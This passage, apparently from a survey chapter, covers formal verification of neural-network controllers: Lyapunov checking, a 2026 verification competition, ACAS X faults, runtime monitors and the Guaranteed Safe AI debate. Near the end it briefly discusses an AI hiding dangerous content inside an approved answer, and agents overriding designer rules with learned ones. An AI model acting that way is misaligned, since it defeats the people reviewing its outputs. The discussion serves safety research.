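| Epidemic in ten places, no controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | V falls for all infection levels from 0 to 1 | 77 s |
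| Pendulum, network controller (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | 2 | region of attraction of area 821 | 259 s |
| Vehicle following a circle, network controller (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | 2 | region of attraction of area 24 | 156 s |

All five results leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the times include training. The areas and times in the last two rows are averages over five runs using the design V = ½|G(x) − G(0)|².

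The arm is the hardest of these systems to control and to check. Its controller has four layers of 64 tanh neurons. Most of the 53 minutes went on training and rejected candidates, since checking a valid V took 143 seconds. When Yarbrough and colleagues gave the same V to α,β-CROWN as a single problem, it timed out after an hour. The times for the pendulum were much closer, at 6.5 seconds for Hyperlyve and 14.7 for α,β-CROWN.

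The ten-dimensional result is less impressive than it looks, because if the epidemic dies out exponentially, a suitably weighted sum of the infection levels is already a Liapunov function on this box, and it is linear, with a single region. The networks that Hyperlyve found for three to ten places had between 46 and 256 regions, and the number did not tend to grow with the dimension. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to check the networks for seven or more places within an hour, so breaking V into regions clearly helps.

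A successful check proves that traces starting in a sublevel set of V inside the box end up near the goal. Yarbrough and colleagues describe it as proof of asymptotic stability throughout the box, but a trace can leave the box while V is falling. For example, they also proved that V falls on the box from −10 to 10 for the 2011 system with no polynomial Liapunov function, yet the trace from (10, 10) leaves that box at once. That trace eventually converges, but checking V only inside the box cannot prove this. Hyperlyve could find the largest sublevel set inside the box with little extra computation, because the smallest value of V on the faces of the box occurs at a corner of some region.

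On the pendulum, Hyperlyve took 11 seconds, LyZNet 318 and the two-stage method about 600. These times are not directly comparable, because LyZNet and the two-stage method both proved a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve proved a different claim.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compute regions of attraction. They divide the state space into cells and enclose the plant between linear bounds in each cell. They represent every ReLU neuron exactly, using a binary variable for each one that might be on or off, and a solver finds an upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x). If the check succeeds on the original box, they extend the box ring by ring until the check fails.

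Their most interesting comparison is between networks and a plain quadratic V = xᵀPx, for which they trained only the controller:

| | Area before extension | Area after extension | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, network V | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum, quadratic V | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Vehicle, network V | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Vehicle, quadratic V | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

The network more than doubles the proved area for the pendulum. For the vehicle, the quadratic is far better once the box can grow, and it takes half the time. The pendulum is also an easier problem than most, because its motor can exert about eight times as much torque as gravity and never has to swing the pendulum up in stages.

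Restricting the network also helped. With μ fixed at 0.5, reducing ν from 16 to 1 raised the pendulum's proved area from 232 to 1,511, although each value was run only once. If ν were equal to μ, V would be an exact multiple of |x|². So on these two systems, a V close to a simple quadratic often did best, and anyone training a network should probably try the quadratic first.

Another way to make a network easy to check is to train it on the checker's bounds. The lower bound that α,β-CROWN computes over a box of states varies smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can raise it directly, so the loss can penalise whole boxes instead of sample states. Li and colleagues report that a controller for a quadrotor in a vertical plane was five times faster to verify when trained this way than when trained on counterexamples.

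### The 2026 competition

Research groups compare their checkers every year in a competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. One benchmark has 80 problems about a Liapunov function for a planar quadrotor, which has six state variables. The task in each is to determine whether the stability conditions hold in a ring c₁ < V < c₂, and the time limits average 27 seconds.

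| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 |

NNV and PyRAT could find counterexamples but proved nothing. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which might have favoured its tool, but Vibecheck did just as well. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

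A second benchmark covers safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The tools check whether a safe set respects the constraints and whether the system can ever leave it. Three tools solved all 12 problems, and two more solved 11.

Unlike Lean, these programs do not produce proofs that a small kernel could check, so a user has to trust their code and its rounding. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

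### Learned ranking functions

A network can also serve as a ranking function. For the punctual thermostat that covers 10 to 30 degrees, the number of bad states still to come is

N = ReLU(19 − T) + ReLU(T − 21)

This is a network with two neurons. A solver can use a formula for one step of the thermostat to check that the network is a valid rank, without exploring the thermostat's states. The same two neurons would work for a thermostat with a billion possible temperatures. The goal causes no difficulty either, because the rank is a whole number and so must fall by at least 1 whenever it falls.

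In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) used this idea to verify hardware designs against temporal specifications. They trained ranking networks on random runs of a design paired with an automaton for the negated specification. A solver then checked that the ranks met the condition in Vardi's theorem. On standard circuit designs, their method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers. The controller need not be a neural network, because learning is used only to find the proof.

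### What limits the size of the system

The number of state variables is the first obstacle, as it is for grids. Good bounds avoid much of the splitting, and breaking V into regions avoids more, but most published results for learned controllers still concern two to six variables. The number of neurons matters less directly. Hyperlyve listed all 6.4 million regions of an eight-input network in 16 minutes, but Yarbrough and colleagues did not have to bound a plant in each region.

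Cameras make the first obstacle much worse. Even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels gives the network 1,024 inputs, and almost every combination of pixel values looks like noise. A benchmark in the 2026 competition avoids this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. A second network, placed in front of the controller, generates an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. Each problem is to check whether the steering command stays close to a given linear formula, which falls far short of checking stability. The results also cover only the images that the generator can produce.

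The plant may also be a network. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small ReLU network trained to imitate the equations of motion replaces them, so the checkers don't have to handle sines or cosines. A proof about this network applies to the original equations only where V falls by more than the approximation error can raise it. If the next state in the hand-worked example could be wrong by up to 0.01, the proof would hold only for |x| above 0.02, because V falls by 0.5|x| near the goal. Close enough to the equilibrium, a fixed error is always larger than the decrease in V, so replacing the plant with a network enlarges the region that the proof must exclude.

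## From a proof about a model to a claim about an agent

Zhang and Mackworth asked in 1992 whether the robot will do the right thing. A proof about a model answers that question only as part of a longer argument:

1. Everything that the real agent and its surroundings can do corresponds to some trace of the model.
2. In every trace that meets the specification, the agent does the right thing.
3. Every trace of the model meets the specification.

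It follows that the agent will do the right thing. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Model checkers and Liapunov functions can establish that the model meets its specification, but the other two premises need other evidence.

In 2009, Mackworth thought that robots could sometimes do the right thing and that "we can prove it, sometimes". He believed real robots would never come with complete guarantees, and asked instead for guarantees that hold to within some small margin.

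### Physical systems and their models

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the classic objection that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, but cannot settle whether a running program, which is a physical process, matches it. Fetzer was writing about ordinary programs, whose designers at least know what machine will run them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that a robot's designers know its environment only in part. For example, wheels wear down, sensors drift, and people walk into the room.

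Fetzer was right that the premise about the model is empirical. Engineers can still make it more likely to be true by assuming less, for example by assuming only that a disturbance stays within a bound instead of predicting it.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) verifies a neural network controller for a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind shifts by at most 1 unit, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network takes the previous sensor reading s₀ and the present one s₁, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The only fact the proof needs about the network is that its output is within 1.25 of s₀ − 2s₁ when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

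Some algebra shows why this is enough. Let p₀ and p₁ be the car's last two positions, measured from the centre of the road. With no steering and no change in the wind, the car would repeat its last move and arrive at 2p₁ − p₀. Without errors, the command p₀ − 2p₁ would therefore put it exactly in the centre. The wind can add an error of up to 1, the network less than 1.25, and the sensor up to 0.75, because its latest reading counts twice. The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the centre. Its next reading is then below 3.25, where the condition on the network still applies, so the same argument holds at every later step.

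The proof doesn't need a wind forecast, but its limits are still claims about the world. A single shift of 1.5 could produce a reading of 3.7, and the proof assumes nothing about how the network responds to that. The model also sets no limit on the wind speed or the steering. If the wind shifts by 1 in the same direction at every step, after 100 steps it pushes the car sideways at 100 units per step, and the model lets the car steer against it just as fast. A real car would have left the road long before then. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but a proof about a real car would need both of these limits as well.

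### Faults in a real collision-avoidance system

Simple models can still expose faults in real designs. ACAS X, the successor to the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS II, takes its advice from a large table of scores. Its developers computed the scores by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues checked this advice using KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X.

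In one model of an encounter between two aircraft, one flies straight, and the pilot of the other responds to advice after a delay by accelerating up or down until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. Formulas proved for this model give the positions and speeds at which a given piece of advice prevents a near miss, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

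Suppose that both aircraft are level at the same height and the system advises one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If its pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the advised speed and gains 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet. The advice is therefore safe only if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet.

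Jeannin and colleagues compared their formulas with the actual table and found cases where the advice conflicted with the safety theorem. Not all such conflicts are faults, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later. The researchers therefore also worked out when such a correction would come in time.

A model has to meet a much lower standard to reveal a fault than to prove safety. A near miss in which the pilot obeys and the other aircraft flies straight could happen, so it matters even if the model leaves out many other encounters. A safety proof has to cover those other encounters too, including ones where the other aircraft turns or the pilot ignores the advice.

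### Monitors and fallback controllers

An agent can also check its assumptions while it is running. In a simplex architecture, an unverified advanced controller normally drives the system, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor decides when to switch. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of formal methods for AI, describes a version in which the monitor looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety from there.

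A robot moving towards a wall at speed v can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop. If the wall is at distance d, the robot can stop in time when B = v²/4 − d is at most 0. B stays constant during braking, which makes it a barrier for the braking controller. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates whether B would still be at most 0 after another tenth of a second of the hardest possible acceleration, say 1 metre per second squared. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 10.5 centimetres in that tenth of a second and reach 1.1 metres per second, from which it needs about 30 centimetres to stop. The monitor therefore applies the brakes if the wall is less than 41 centimetres away. The advanced controller can be a neural network of any size, because the proof doesn't depend on what it does.

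The proof depends on the brakes, which may be weaker on a wet floor than the model assumes. Another monitor can compare the robot's measured motion with the model's predictions and slow the robot down when they disagree. This would detect a brake that has gradually worn out, but it wouldn't help a robot that first meets a wet patch while braking for the wall, because the fallback relies on the assumption that has just failed. A fallback is therefore most useful when it relies on weaker assumptions than the controller it replaces.

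Engineers can also test a model against recorded traces before relying on it. A single trace that the model does not allow shows that the model is wrong, but it could still be wrong however many traces match. Mackworth describes such tests on a soccer robot that Pinar Muyan-Özçelik programmed to find, chase and kick a ball. The robot kept kicking the ball in simulation and in a variety of real trials, and in certain circumstances he and his colleagues could prove that it always would. The trials tested whether the proof's assumptions were reasonable for a real camera and floor.

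In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. One reason is that a planner uses the model to choose its actions, so it may steer towards the rare states where the model is wrongly optimistic.

### Ethical requirements as constraints

Even a perfect model does not determine what to require of the agent. Mackworth suggested stating ethical requirements as constraints, and his chapter *Architectures and Ethics for Robots* (2011) proposes constraint satisfaction as a firmer technical foundation for codes of robot ethics.

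The soccer robot shows what this might look like. Its specification is four constraints in order of priority: keep the ball in the image, centre it, turn the base to face it, and be at the ball. The controller goes back to a higher constraint whenever that constraint fails. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have the same structure. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders; and it must protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. Mackworth thought the laws naive. They are not in a formal language, and Asimov's plots mostly depend on the difference between their literal and sensible readings. To follow them, a robot would also have to be able to predict the consequences of its actions.

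Some requirements are easy to formalise. "The arm moves slower than 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within a metre" needs a safety automaton with one stable state. "The robot does not harm people" is much harder, because no sensor measures harm. A designer has to replace harm with something measurable, such as the force of a collision, and the robot may then meet the specification while hurting someone in another way.

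Ranking the constraints doesn't resolve every conflict. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues point out in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that Asimov's laws don't determine what a robot should do when two people are in danger and it can save only one. Ordering the laws doesn't help, because the conflict is within the highest one. The rule "harm as few people as possible" might work better, but checking it requires comparing one trace with others, which for-all automata cannot do. A strict ban on risking harm would forbid almost everything, because nearly every action carries some risk, so someone has to decide what probability of harm is acceptable.

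Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a property must be specified before it can be verified, and that TLA+, a specification language based on Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions, cannot express some properties.

The best reply is to claim only what the proof shows. A proof that the arm respects its speed limit is useful even if nobody can define harm, as long as nobody presents it as a proof that the robot is ethical. Writing the constraint down also lets other people read it and object to it, which is difficult when a robot has learned its priorities from training data.

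### Errors in the proof

The proof itself may be wrong. Several tools in the 2026 neural-network competition gave wrong answers, and a proof can also treat a network's rounded numbers as real numbers. A proof can allow for rounding by treating it as one more bounded disturbance, so Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, overstates the problem when he argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it makes the conclusions irrelevant. But the proof has to leave room for the rounding error, and the errors in the car example already add up to exactly 3, which leaves none. Requiring the network's output to be within 1.24 of the ideal command, instead of 1.25, would leave enough room for any ordinary rounding error.

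Machine-checked proofs remove most of the remaining doubt, because a small kernel checks every step. Mistakes can still occur when two proofs are combined. The proof that the car is safe combines a solver's result about the network with a theorem about the car, and earlier researchers combined such results on paper. Daggitt and colleagues generate both statements from a single specification, so both are certain to concern the same condition. They did this in four proof assistants, and in Rocq they also proved that a continuous-time model of a medical device is safe. Users still have to trust the solver that checks the network.

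AI has made software proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows this with proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. But easier proofs do not make the premises about the model and the specification any more certain. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine those most carefully.

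### Agents with beliefs and goals

Some agents choose what to do by reasoning about what they believe and want. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommend giving these high-level choices to a separate program and model checking that program. Mathematical analysis and simulation then cover the continuous control, and physical tests cover the hardware.

The program contains beliefs, goals and plans. For example, if the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, its plan might be to go to the shop, buy food, go home and eat. These programs usually respond to yes-or-no reports, such as whether a reading has passed a threshold, so their states are discrete even though the world is continuous. The model checker explores every way the program could run in an environment that can send it any reports.

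The properties it checks concern the agent's choices and not their effects. One of Fisher and colleagues' examples, where B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends", is

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

In words, an agent never intends φ if it expects φ to eventually have a bad result. Fisher and colleagues take this approach because no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will cause. They also want to judge agents somewhat as we judge people, whom we consider safe if they competently choose the safest option given what they know. This kind of check distinguishes a robot that knowingly endangers someone from one that does so by mistake.

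Taken literally, the formula is too strong, because a robot that once believed a bridge was unsafe could never plan to cross it, even after learning that engineers had repaired it. Using □(B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ) instead fixes this by ruling out the intention only while the agent holds the belief.

A more serious weakness is that an agent can pass the check while ignorant of its surroundings. If a robot's camera never detects people, the robot never believes that anyone is in its way, so it can run someone over without violating any property of this kind. Fisher and colleagues' method lets engineers also add statements about the environment and derive claims about the whole system. Here they would need a statement such as "if a person is within two metres, the agent believes so within a tenth of a second", which only tests of the real camera can support.

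Bremner and colleagues applied the method to a robot with a separate layer for ethical reasoning. A simulation inside the robot predicts the consequences of each possible action, including for people nearby. A planner suggests new actions when doing nothing might allow someone to come to harm, and a decision module chooses among them all. They used Asimov's laws as a simple test case, without endorsing them, and verified that the decision module follows these laws. They describe their controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning, and also ran experiments on real robots.

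They accept that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. The proof assumes that the simulation's predictions are correct, but these depend on crude assumptions about how a person will move, so the problem of an inadequate model recurs in the robot's own simulation.

### Agents that learn

A proof about an agent's program may no longer apply once the agent changes its own rules. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, or for open systems that agents can join and leave. Repeating the whole verification after every change may be difficult or impossible, so she wants agents to check themselves while they run.

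In her method, a designer writes rules for when to check, what should be true over some interval, and what to do if it isn't. For example, when a person enters the room, the robot's speed should stay below a limit for the next minute unless the person leaves. If the speed goes above the limit, the robot stops and replaces the component that made the plan. The designer chooses which conditions to monitor and how often, which keeps the monitoring overhead down.

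This method complements a proof but cannot replace one. A monitor can never detect that an "eventually" property has failed, and it may detect a dangerous action too late to prevent it. Costantini also suggests that an agent could use learned ethical rules to override behaviour that its designers built in. That might correct a bad specification, but the agent would then be following rules that no person had reviewed.

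### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues extend this kind of argument to advanced AI in general. They propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, allow for more than can really happen.

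Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. This objection is weaker against designs that check the AI's outputs. If an AI designs a controller for a power grid, the verifier can check the controller without analysing the AI. His stronger objection is that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

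The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proof would not need to predict the course of a disease. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect someone, so a checker could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is a good example of how a cautious model can make a question easier. But the check requires reliable limits on how proteins interact,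 which the reply admits is beyond current abilities, and it would miss DNA that does harm without a virus, such as a gene for a toxin.

The reply also denies that the proposal promises certainty. A guarantee might be that some event has a probability of at most 1%, and might cover only a short period, with a fallback controller ready to take over. To stop an AI from hiding something dangerous in an approved answer, the verifier could require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most designs and programs have many correct versions, so the verifier would usually have to accept a looser limit on the AI's choice.

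The two positions overlap. The reply accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains, software and hardware. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so the risks of machine-learning systems would still need other solutions. The two sides disagree mainly about how many physical and biological systems anyone can model soundly, and how soon.

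*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit on any sound verification system whose proofs a computer can list. The limit holds however much computing power is available, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, extended Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI and concluded that the result supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. Such results rule out a verifier that settles every case but, like the undecidability of hybrid automata, do not prevent engineers from proving properties of a particular system, especially one designed to make the proof easy.

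Dalrymple's plans have changed since 2024. The Safeguarded AI programme, which he led at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally focused on controlling physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones. It would instead build tools for a wider range of proofs, and his leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann, who now directs the programme, said in May 2026 that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely.

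The programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity, where the premise about the model is easier to defend than for a robot or a virus. It still aims to verify physical systems, such as power grids, that have neural controllers. For these systems, Ammann wants AI to search for certificates that a small, trusted program can check. Her standard example is a Liapunov function.
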